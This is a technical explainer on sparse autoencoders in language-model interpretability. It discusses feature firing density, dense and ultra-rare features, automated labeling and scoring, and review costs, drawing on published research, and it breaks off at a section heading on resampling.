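# Using firing density, feature splitting and hierarchy to group and prioritize the features of sparse autoencoders

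## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of too many features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one. Interpretability researchers use it to work out what goes on inside the larger network. The autoencoder rewrites each signal as a sum of a few components, called features, from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The main practical drawback is that these lists run to thousands or millions of features, too many for anyone to read.

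### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers that depends on the token and the text before it. These numbers are called activations, and the list is called an activation vector. In some layers, each position in the list is a neuron, so the obvious way to interpret the network is to study one neuron at a time.

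Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model with 512 neurons that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, but most concepts are absent from most inputs. The network can therefore give each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons, and let the directions overlap a little, since two given concepts rarely appear together. Each neuron then contributes to many directions.

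A shortage of neurons may not be the only reason a neuron fires in several contexts. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires in two contexts. This persuaded the team to leave the language model unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

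### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector. The encoder turns it into $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually much larger than the length of $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

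Training adjusts the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, and the vectors $d_i$ to minimize the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)$$

Each index $i$ refers to one feature, which many papers call a "latent". The feature's activation on input $x$ is $f_i(x)$, and the feature fires when this number is above zero. Its decoder direction, $d_i$, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The dictionary size, or width, is $n$. L0 is the average number of features that fire on one input. A concept is a property of the input that a person could name, and the equations do not guarantee that features correspond to concepts.

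The first term of the loss measures reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Researchers want to keep L0 low, but L0 is a count, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the activations instead. For example, suppose the input has only one feature and equals $a$ times a unit vector $d$, which is in the dictionary. The loss is then $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore produces sparsity by setting weak activations to zero, but it also makes strong activations too low by $\lambda/2$.

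The penalty also has a loophole, because training could bring it near zero without changing the reconstruction by making every activation tiny and every decoder vector long. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix the decoder vectors at length 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. That later work studies Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 production model from the AI company Anthropic.

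Under the top-k rule, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss can be reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. The researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested whether this removes the shrinkage. They froze the set of active features on each input and refitted only the activations for the best reconstruction. The activations rose on average in dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty, which means they had been too low, but they did not rise in top-k dictionaries.

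Top-k has a drawback too, because it gives every token exactly $k$ features, however little there is to describe. A variant applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so the number of features can vary from one token to the next. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that this variant has lower reconstruction error than plain top-k at an L0 of 32 on both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, two openly available language models.

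Researchers have to choose the dictionary size $n$, and in practice their computing budget strongly influences the choice. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary and $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each point in activation space its own feature, but the result would have no structure worth studying.

The same construction works on text-embedding models, which turn a whole document into one vector for use in search. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained separate top-k dictionaries on the embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. Their three main configurations range from 3,072 features with $k = 16$ to 9,216 features with $k = 64$. Each input is an abstract rather than a token, so the firing counts are not directly comparable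 with those from a language model.

### Writing a label and scoring it

A trained dictionary comes without names. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, supply them with a loop that is now fairly standard:

1. They run a large text sample, in their case 10 million tokens, through the model and the autoencoder, and record where each feature fires.
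2. They show a language model 40 short passages that fire the feature, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a short description. This is the label.
3. They give a language model the label and a fresh set of passages, and have it predict which ones fire the feature. The label score measures how well the predictions match the record.

Research groups differ mainly in what they ask the scoring model to predict. Bricken and colleagues had Claude 2 write each label from 49 examples, then predict how strongly the feature fires at every token of 60 new ones. They scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and true values. Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no questions, which are cheaper. In their "detection" test, the model decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In "fuzzing", it decides whether the marked tokens are the ones where the feature fires. O'Neill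 and colleagues ask the model for a confidence between −1 and +1 on six unseen abstracts, three of which fire the feature. Their median correlations with actual firing were 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning and 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics, though with only six abstracts per feature, each score is coarse.

Yes-or-no answers allow two standard measures. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. Recall is the share of real firings that the label predicts. F1 combines them so that a poor value on either one drags the result down:

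$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here $TP$ counts correct predictions of firing, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but is labeled "the word *stop*". If 50 of every 1,000 uses of "stop" come in those phrases, the label has a recall of 100%, a precision of 5% and an F1 of just under 10%. The label would still score highly on a test that mostly rewards recall.

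The mix of test passages affects a label's score as much as the formula does. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 10,000, and its label catches 90% of those passages but wrongly flags 1% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of firing and silent passages, the label's precision is about 99%. On ordinary text it is about 0.9%, because silent passages are so much more common. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted their test examples to match real frequencies, many features' scores fell close to zero. A rare feature's label score therefore means little without knowing how the tester chose the silent passages.

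The judging step looks reasonably sound, but the labels themselves are less reliable. For *C2R* (2026), three people repeated the loop by hand on 30 features, and the model judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with 97.3% of their predictions. For the LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents*, researchers read the automatic labels of 50 features from a Gemma 2 dictionary and judged that 38% failed. Some of the failed labels were too broad or too narrow, some were wrong, and some described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. Labels written by human experts scored lower than the automatic ones.

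A high score can also be misleading. Bricken and colleagues ran their loop on a copy of the language model with randomly shuffled weights, and its features had a *higher* median score than the original model's. Many of the shuffled model's features fired only on one particular token, which makes a label easy to write and confirm.

### How long reading would take

The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 features, for a layer of 512 neurons. Their largest has 131,072, the same number as the dictionary that *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses for one layer of the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Templeton and colleagues' largest has 33,554,432, usually rounded to 34 million.

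Some measured reading speeds exist. For *DECODE* (2026), three experts spent 127, 112 and 132 minutes on 138, 167 and 168 features, or about 0.8 minutes each. They were sorting features into diagnostic categories, which is quicker than writing a description from nothing and testing it on weak activations as well as strong ones. Five minutes for that fuller job is an assumption, and probably a kind one. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the totals are:

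| Dictionary size | At 0.8 minutes per feature | At 5 minutes per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 55 hours | 341 hours (about 2 months) |
| 131,072 | 1,750 hours (about 10 months) | 10,900 hours (5.5 years) |
| 33,554,432 | 447,000 hours (224 years) | 2.8 million hours (1,400 years) |

With patience, one person could review every feature in the smallest of these. But when Bricken and colleagues had an annotator score features and neurons by hand, they stopped at 162 and called the work labor intensive.

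Automation lowers the cost of labeling features but doesn't solve the whole problem. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels costs 200 dollars per million features. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, elsewhere gives a cost of 1,300 dollars for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, compared with roughly 200,000 dollars using earlier methods. Scoring labels costs more than writing them. Fuzzing with an open model costs about 676 dollars per 100,000 features, or about 227,000 dollars for a dictionary of 34 million. More careful methods use far more computation. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that tests and revises its own descriptions of what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. The agent uses about 0.76 million tokens per feature, or around 100 billion for a dictionary of 131,072.

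Once the features are labeled, a person would still need 23 working years to read all 34 million labels at five seconds each, and many of the labels would be wrong. Templeton and colleagues call exploring features at this scale an important open problem and do not offer a solution.

### Three signals that need no reading

They did, however, find that about 65% of their 34 million features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. They found this by counting, without reading any features, and it cut the list to around 12 million. The same count gives every feature's firing density, which is the fraction of inputs on which its activation is above zero. The average density over a dictionary is L0 divided by $n$, so with fewer than 300 active features per token, the average in the 34-million dictionary is below one in 100,000.

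Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller dictionary. For example, a single feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) split into three. Hierarchy concerns features within one dictionary. A child is a narrower feature that fires almost only when a broader feature, its parent, fires. A parent and its children form a feature family. A program can compute all of this from activations and decoder directions before anyone reads any passages.

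Firing density, feature splitting and hierarchy help researchers decide which features to discard unread, which to group into families that share one label, and what level of detail to examine. Density helps most with discarding, while splitting and hierarchy help with the other two decisions, but these uses overlap. For instance, O'Neill and colleagues describe their families as a dense parent with several sparser children, so density also helps tell a parent from a child.

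## Firing density and the features that fire most often

Firing density is the cheapest of the three signals, because measuring it takes nothing more than counting. On a sample of $N$ inputs, the density of feature $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x) > 0\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the feature fires on input $x$ and 0 when it does not.

### Why the densities add up to L0

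Adding the densities of all $n$ features and swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x) > 0\big] = L_0$$

The inner sum is the number of features active on one input, and its average over inputs is L0 by definition. The mean density is therefore L0 divided by $n$, regardless of what the features represent. With 64 active features out of 16,384, the mean density is 0.39%. With 128 active out of 131,072, it is 0.098%, a quarter of that, even though twice as many features fire on each input.

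This is why a density threshold chosen for one dictionary can't be reused for another. A feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens has half the mean density in the smaller dictionary and twice the mean density in the larger one. Discarding every feature below 0.1% would remove only fairly rare features from the smaller dictionary, but would remove ordinary features from the larger one. Stating the threshold as a multiple of L0/$n$ only partly solves this, because dictionaries with the same L0 can distribute their firings differently across features.

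Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, compared three kinds of dictionary for the small language model GPT-2, all with an L0 of 32. The median density was 0.43% with the plain top-k rule, 0.24% with a rule that also weighs each feature's estimated effect on the model's predictions, and 1.10% in a dictionary trained to reproduce the model's output instead of its activations. The dictionary with the lowest median also had the most features with a density above 10%.

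The ordering of the medians is probably more reliable than their exact values. Half of a dictionary's $n$ features fire at or above the median density, so L0 must be at least $n/2$ times the median. Other dictionaries in the paper have 15,360 features, and at that size a median of 1.10% would require an L0 of at least 84. The medians come from a sample of features, which may have fired more often than the rest.

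The same identity limits how many features can be dense. If $m$ features each fire on more than a fraction $t$ of tokens, together they contribute more than $mt$ to L0, so $m$ must be smaller than L0/$t$. At an L0 of 64, fewer than 640 features can fire on more than 10% of tokens, however large the dictionary is.

### The Llama Scope thresholds

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, released 256 dictionaries for the open language model Llama-3.1-8B, half with about 32,000 features and half with about 131,000. They used density to check that training had gone well, with two rules of thumb:

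- About 10% of features should stay silent over 100,000 tokens. Larger dictionaries may have a higher share.
- Fewer than 2% should fire on more than a tenth of tokens.

They found both numbers by experience. They took too many features that fired often as a sign that the features would be hard to interpret, and too many silent features as a sign that the sparsity constraint was too strict.

A finished dictionary can't break the second rule's 2% limit as long as its L0 stays near 50. He and colleagues set L0 to 50, so fewer than 500 features can fire on more than a tenth of tokens, which is 1.5% of the smaller dictionaries and 0.4% of the larger ones. The limit could matter early in training, because they begin with 4,096 active features per token and reduce the number to 50 over the first tenth of the run. It would also matter in a dictionary of 16,384 features with an L0 of 256, where up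 to 2,560 features, or 16%, could be dense.

He and colleagues also report that the wider dictionaries shift toward lower densities. The mean has to fall, because 50 active features give a mean density of 0.15% in the smaller dictionaries and 0.038% in the larger ones. The shift alone is not evidence that the wider dictionaries' features are more specific. To find that out, an analyst has to compare what the features fire on.

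### Reading the histogram

Densities within one dictionary can range from below one in a million to nearly 100%. On a linear axis, almost every feature would fall in the first bar of a histogram, so researchers plot $\log_{10} p_i$. A density of 10% is plotted at −1, 1% at −2 and 0.1% at −3. Features that never fired need a separate bar because their density is zero, which has no logarithm.

In a histogram of log firing density, most features usually form one broad hump, with a thin tail of dense features to the right. Some dictionaries also have a separate cluster of ultra-rare features far to the left. The mean density often lies to the right of the hump's peak because a few dense features raise it a lot. One feature that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 500 features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens.

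### What counts as an input

A feature's firing density depends on the corpus, and Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this to compare collections of text in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They run two collections through the same language model and dictionary, subtract each feature's frequency in one from its frequency in the other, and look at the features with the largest differences. They tested the method on film descriptions with known genres. GPT-5 graded how well the top five features matched the true genre on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average grade was 0.75.

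Even the length of the documents has an effect. He and colleagues trained on passages of 1,024 tokens. When they tried their dictionaries on documents of 8,192 tokens, L0 rose from 50 to 55, so the mean density was 10% higher. (L0 can vary here because they replace the top-k rule with a fixed activation threshold after training.)

The choice of tokens within a document can matter much more. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur et al., 2025) studies MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports from chest X-rays. The researchers kept only the last of the 1,369 tokens for each X-ray and dropped the fixed wording of the prompt. This reduced one example from 4,348 tokens to 176, so a feature that fires only on the remaining tokens has a density about 25 times higher than it would with every token included.

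Jiang and colleagues count documents instead of tokens: a feature's frequency is the share of documents in which it fires. The two counts can disagree widely. Suppose that documents are 1,000 tokens long and that a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens. If the firings are scattered at random, the share of documents with at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If the firings come in runs of 100, with one run per document, the feature fires in only 1% of documents. A feature for a common punctuation pattern and a feature for a narrow topic could therefore have the same token density but very different document densities. A 10% cutoff also means something different for documents than for tokens. When Jiang and colleagues tested label quality, they sampled features that fire in more than 10% of documents, which a feature can easily do without being dense by token count.

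In a dictionary trained on a text-embedding model, a feature's density is the share of documents it fires on, so thresholds developed for tokens don't apply. The mean densities in the dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues are 0.52% for the smallest and 0.69% for the largest. Jiang and colleagues instead start from a language model's token activations and take each feature's highest activation in a document.

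### Sampling error and features that never fire

Any density measured on a sample of tokens is an estimate. If a feature fires $c$ times in the sample and the firings are independent, the count has a standard error of about $\sqrt{c}$ and a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{c}$. Bouzid and colleagues found a feature that fired on 159 of 500,000 token positions, a density of 0.032%. The relative error is 8%, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.027% to 0.037%. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 firings, so a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens needs a sample of about 10 million tokens.

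In practice, the error is larger than this, because tokens from the same document resemble each other. He et al. shuffle their training data for that reason. If the 159 firings came in groups of four, there would be only about 40 independent events, and the relative error would be 16%. Resampling whole documents instead of single tokens gives a more accurate estimate of the error.

A count of zero doesn't show that the density is zero. A feature with true density $p$ stays silent on $N$ independent inputs with probability

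$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

This probability falls to 5% when $p = \ln(20)/N$, or about $3/N$. If a feature never fires on $N$ inputs, that is therefore good evidence that its density is below $3/N$, but not evidence for any stronger claim. For the 100,000 tokens of the Llama Scope rule, the bound is 0.003%, or one token in 33,000. That is only about 13 times lower than the mean density in the wider dictionaries, so some of the silent features may be working normally. Llama Scope says that its silent 10% includes ultra-rare features as well as possible training failures. On a sample of 10 million tokens, the bound falls to three in 10 million.

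The bound also applies to one feature at a time. If a dictionary had 10,000 features that each fired on exactly one in 33,000 tokens on average, about 500 of them would never fire in a sample of 100,000 tokens, just by chance.

### Does density predict interpretability?

Bouzid and colleagues wrote and scored labels for 16,299 of the 16,384 features in their dictionary, and found no correlation between density and F1. The evidence so far therefore doesn't support using density to skip features that are likely to be unreadable. The feature with 159 firings has the label "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" and an F1 of 0.97, even though it fires about 50 times less often than the dictionary's mean of 1.6%. Two of the most frequent features, which fire on 99.3% and 86.8% of samples, scored 0.40 and 0.67.

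These numbers have several limitations. Where possible, the test used equal numbers of samples where the feature fires and samples where it doesn't, and it drew the firing samples from the top fifth of activations. A feature with 159 firings can't supply the intended 100 strong examples, so its score must rest on a smaller set. The balanced mix also makes rare features like this one score better than they would on ordinary reports, where tokens that don't activate them are far more common. For the densest features, the test leaves out the weaker activations, which cover most of the text. The few densest features also hardly affect a correlation over 16,000 features, so the correlation is weak evidence about them.

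In the same study, density did correlate with the effect of steering, which means adding a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations to change what the model writes. Among 50 features with an F1 above 0.85, those that fired more often had stronger effects on the intended topic (a rank correlation of 0.40). Bouzid and colleagues suggest that the model represents frequent features better. The sample is small and includes only well-labeled features, but the result counts against treating frequent features as less useful.

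Jiang and colleagues also sorted features by frequency, to study how well an ordinary text embedding predicts whether a feature fires in a document. They measured this with average precision (AP). Random guessing gives an AP equal to the feature's frequency $f$, so common features score higher even when the classifier is guessing. To correct for this, they rescaled AP to $(AP - f)/(1 - f)$ and compared features within frequency bins. Predictability varied widely inside every bin. The 20 features they sampled from the most predictable tenth and the 20 from the least predictable tenth had similar label scores. This suggests that a feature can be hard to predict from an embedding and still have a good label, but the analysis doesn't test whether label quality depends on frequency.

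An average label score can also hide a problem with frequent features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that a plain average gives a feature that fires constantly the same weight as one that hardly fires. They prefer to weight each score $s_i$ by density:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_i p_i s_i$$

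Weighting each feature's score by its firing density gives the average score of a firing picked at random. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and an L0 of 64. If 100 dense features each fire on 20% of tokens and score 0.5, and all the others score 0.8, the plain average is 0.80. The dense features account for 20 of the 64 firings on a typical token, so the weighted average is 0.71. The weighted average describes the active features an analyst will see on a given sentence, but it changes with the corpus because the densities do.

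### Are dense features a training artifact?

Researchers usually call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Such features seem out of place in a method designed to produce sparse ones, and their top examples often look unrelated. Researchers have disagreed about whether dense features are a by-product of training or come from signals in the language model that are present on a large share of tokens.

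Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense features reflect real signals. Most of their work uses Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B. These dictionaries use the JumpReLU rule, which sets a feature's activation to zero when it falls below that feature's learned threshold. The shares they report imply that the dictionary with 16,384 features at layer 25, the model's last, has roughly 105 dense features. These features make up only 0.6% of the dictionary, but they must account for at least 10 of the features active on an average token.

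Their main test was to remove the suspected cause and train again:

1. They trained a top-k dictionary on layer 25 and found the subspace that its dense features span, meaning every direction that can be built from them.
2. They removed that subspace from all the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left.
3. As a control, they did the same with the subspace of an equal number of features that were not dense.

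Almost no dense features appeared after the dense subspace was removed, but they did appear after the control removal. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 features. If the training procedure alone produced dense features, it should have produced them in all three cases, so this is good evidence that the cause lies in the activations. It doesn't show that the language model uses the signals, or that a person could name them.

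Sun and colleagues found that dense features only partly reflect the directions of greatest variation, which contribute most to the reconstruction error. One pair lines up with the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, but the other dense features don't lie mainly in the top five components.

The second piece of evidence is geometric. Dense features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. For each feature, Sun and colleagues computed

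$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\big(e_i, e_j\big)\cdot\cos\big(d_i, d_j\big)$$

where $e_i$ is the feature's row of encoder weights and $d_i$ its decoder direction. When both cosines are close to −1, their product is close to 1. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but the researchers looked for such cases and found none. Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in top-k dictionaries.

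The pairs arise because a feature's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. Two features that each fire on 40% of tokens may therefore represent one signal that is present on 80%.

Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense features levels off within about 100,000 training steps and doesn't fall with longer training. This rules out noise from late in the run as the cause. It is weaker evidence against the artifact hypothesis in general, because a flaw in the training objective could also produce dense features that appear early and persist.

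The earlier workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that training runs that start from different random weights find the same dense subspace, but not the same dense features within it. This is because, when two signals $a$ and $b$ are present on nearly every token, a pair of features for $a$ and $b$ and a pair for $a+b$ and $a-b$ both reconstruct the activations and add about the same amount to L0, so training does not strongly favor either pair. A single dense feature may therefore be a mixture of signals even when the subspace is real.

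### What dense features represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, each with an automatic test. They describe the tests' cutoffs as reasonable choices for illustration.

| Class | What the features follow | Test | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph: mostly before layer 10. Text: throughout |
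| Context-binding | An idea that is prominent in the current document | More than 75% of changes under steering go the right way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 20% of the encoder weight lies in the 10 weakest output directions | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character | Last layer |
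| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | Early layers |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variation | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | One pair at most layers |

Position features are the easiest to accept as dense. A model has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict a period, so this information is relevant at every token.

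The nullspace features affect predictions less directly. A language model's final matrix turns the last activation vector into a score for each possible next token, and some directions barely affect any score. A large value in one of these directions still lengthens the vector. Because the model rescales the vector to a standard length before computing the scores, the vector's other components shrink and the prediction becomes less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one such feature, the uncertainty of the model's predictions changed substantially. The change was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. Other nullspace features had almost no effect, and their role is unknown.

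The context-binding class matters most for labeling. One pair of features at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test such pairs, Sun and colleagues steered the model toward each feature in turn as it continued a text, then used a second model to judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 best pairs, the second model made no clear choice in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents.

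These features look meaningless when the passages come from all over the corpus, as they do in the standard labeling loop. When Sun and colleagues labeled one of them from a single document, the labels were specific, such as mentions of a particular band, but labels from several documents were vague, such as references to specific entities or concepts. A dense feature with a poor label score may therefore have a clear role in each document. Sun and colleagues also can't rule out that such a feature represents something abstract that nobody has managed to describe.

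The six classes account for less than half of the dense features. This share varies by layer. At layer 25, nullspace features make up 40% of the dense features and alphabet features 20%. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the unclassified features are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They classified features from only one language model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer.

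Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also found plausible interpretations for six of the 10 densest features in a much larger dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a model's layers will compute instead of reconstructing activations. Many of the interpretations involved grammar or how the text divides into tokens. *Circuits Updates* calls it surprising that such broad features survived, since a dictionary of that size has plenty of room to split them. It found no opposite pairs and notes that there is no reason to expect any, since a transcoder's features represent computations and not positions along a line. An analyst should therefore not assume that dense features come in pairs in every kind of dictionary.

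### Penalizing, filtering or keeping them

Some researchers would rather train dictionaries without dense features. An ordinary limit on L0 doesn't achieve this, because L0 is the sum of the feature densities, so one feature at 50% adds as much as 500 features at 0.1%. A penalty that grows faster than density falls more heavily on the dense feature. If densities are squared, for example, the single feature adds 0.25 to the penalty and the 500 rare ones add 0.0005 in total. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) change the sparsity penalty so that it depends on how firings are spread over the features, which pushes training to replace dense features with rarer ones.

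The main objection, from a reader's comment on that post, is that the dense features might be directions of a subspace that the model really uses on most tokens. Splitting them up could then raise the interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. The retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues strengthens this objection. If the signal is in the activations, a density penalty doesn't remove it, so the autoencoder must either leave it out of the reconstruction or spread it over many features that look more specific than they are.

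Filtering out dense features is easier to defend, because it changes only what the analyst looks at. Learning that a feature with density $p$ has fired gives $-\log_2 p$ bits of information. That is one bit for a feature that fires on half of all tokens, and about 10 bits for one that fires on 0.1%. Dense features are therefore mostly unhelpful for finding what is distinctive about a sentence.

Once a dictionary is finished, it is sensible to keep the dense features but move them to a separate list. At five minutes each, the roughly 105 dense features at layer 25 would take about nine hours to review, or less if the analyst reads each opposite pair as one signed quantity, $f_i - f_j$. The six automatic tests can come first, since most of them need only weights or simple correlations. For features that pass none of the tests, it is worth trying to write labels from one document at a time.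 Any that still have no explanation should be labeled "unexplained" rather than "noise".

Dense features should stay in when measuring reconstruction or tracing how the model reaches its output, because removing them can change the model's predictions. Researchers searching for families of features should set them aside at first, since a feature that fires on most tokens fires alongside almost every other feature and can look like the parent of unrelated ones.

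## Dead and ultra-rare features

Features that seldom or never fire are at the opposite end of the histogram from the dense features. A dead feature never fires on a stated sample of inputs. An ultra-rare feature fires, but far less often than most features in the dictionary. It may result from a training problem and fire only by accident, or it may represent a concept that is rare in the corpus.

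A dead feature, a training artifact and a feature for an obscure disease can all fire zero times in a sample of 100,000 tokens, so you can't distinguish them with a sample that small. Discarding the dead feature or the artifact does no harm, but discarding the disease feature may remove the only feature for that disease.

### The ultralow density cluster

Bricken and colleagues found that many of their density histograms had two humps. In one dictionary, the lower hump, which they named the ultralow density cluster, was near $10^{-7}$ (one token in 10 million) and the upper one was near $10^{-5}$. Almost all features in the upper hump were interpretable and almost none in the lower hump were, though they describe this as an anecdotal impression and give no scores. They concluded that the cluster was probably an artifact of training the autoencoder and not a property of the language model.

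In small experiments, a density cutoff between the humps often separated the two groups perfectly. In dictionaries with many features and a strong L1 penalty, the humps often overlapped, so the researchers added two statistics computed from the weights alone, the feature's encoder bias, $b_i$, and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors, $e_i \cdot d_i$. Combined with density, these clearly separated the groups again.

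The dot product helps because of what a working feature has to do. Suppose that an activation vector, after the encoder subtracts its offset, is $a$ times the feature's decoder direction $d_i$, which has length 1. The encoder then computes

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a\,(e_i \cdot d_i) + b_i\big)$$

A good reconstruction needs $f_i$ to be close to $a$, so when the bias is small, $e_i \cdot d_i$ must be close to 1. In the run that Bricken and colleagues plotted, the dot products were close to 1 for ordinary features but spread widely around zero for the ultralow features, which also had strongly negative biases. A feature with a dot product near zero barely responds to the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

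A fixed density cutoff is a poor substitute for these checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives 0.01% as an example threshold for calling features dead, with the caveat that it should vary between settings. A 0.01% cutoff would have removed the hump of interpretable features at $10^{-5}$.

### One shared encoder direction

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on a different one-layer language model, and Bricken and colleagues published his summary alongside their paper. He found no dead features, but more than half of the dictionary formed a cluster with firing densities below $10^{-4}$. These features had nearly identical encoder directions but different decoder directions, and 95% of them fired on one input.

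If 10,000 features each fired independently on one token in 10,000, a typical token would activate about one of them, and the chance of 9,500 firing together would be negligible. The cluster is better understood as one detector copied thousands of times in the dictionary, with a different output attached to each copy.

Nanda couldn't find a meaning for the shared direction, but it reappeared when he trained another autoencoder from different random weights, which suggested that it reflected something in the language model. When he forced a new autoencoder to avoid the direction, another cluster of ultra-rare features formed around a different direction.

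A commenter on the replication proposed that these features are dying slowly. Training pushes a useless feature to fire less, but it can adjust the feature's encoder only on inputs where the feature fires. If halving the density always takes the same number of firings, each halving takes twice as many tokens as the one before, so the feature may still be firing occasionally when training ends. This fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that longer training kills more of the ultralow features. However, Nanda's ultra-rare features became more frequent late in training, rising from below $10^{-5}$ to nearly $10^{-4}$, which slow death alone doesn't explain.

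In February 2024, Anthropic published an informal research note that traces the shared direction to neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset from every neuron's activation. For a neuron that is always close to zero, the result is nearly the same number on every token. If the encoder gives that neuron a weight of the opposite sign to this number, their product is negative and nearly constant, so it acts as an extra negative bias.

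According to the note, the ultra-rare features never learned a useful decoder direction, so firing only made the loss worse. Training increased their weights on the weakly active neurons, where the weights act as a negative bias, and reduced their other weights toward zero. The useful features had similar weights on the weakly active neurons but also had large weights elsewhere. This would explain why the direction reappears across training runs without having a meaning, since the weakly active neurons belong to the language model and are the same in every run. The note's explanation is that the L1 penalty kills features before they become useful.

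### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

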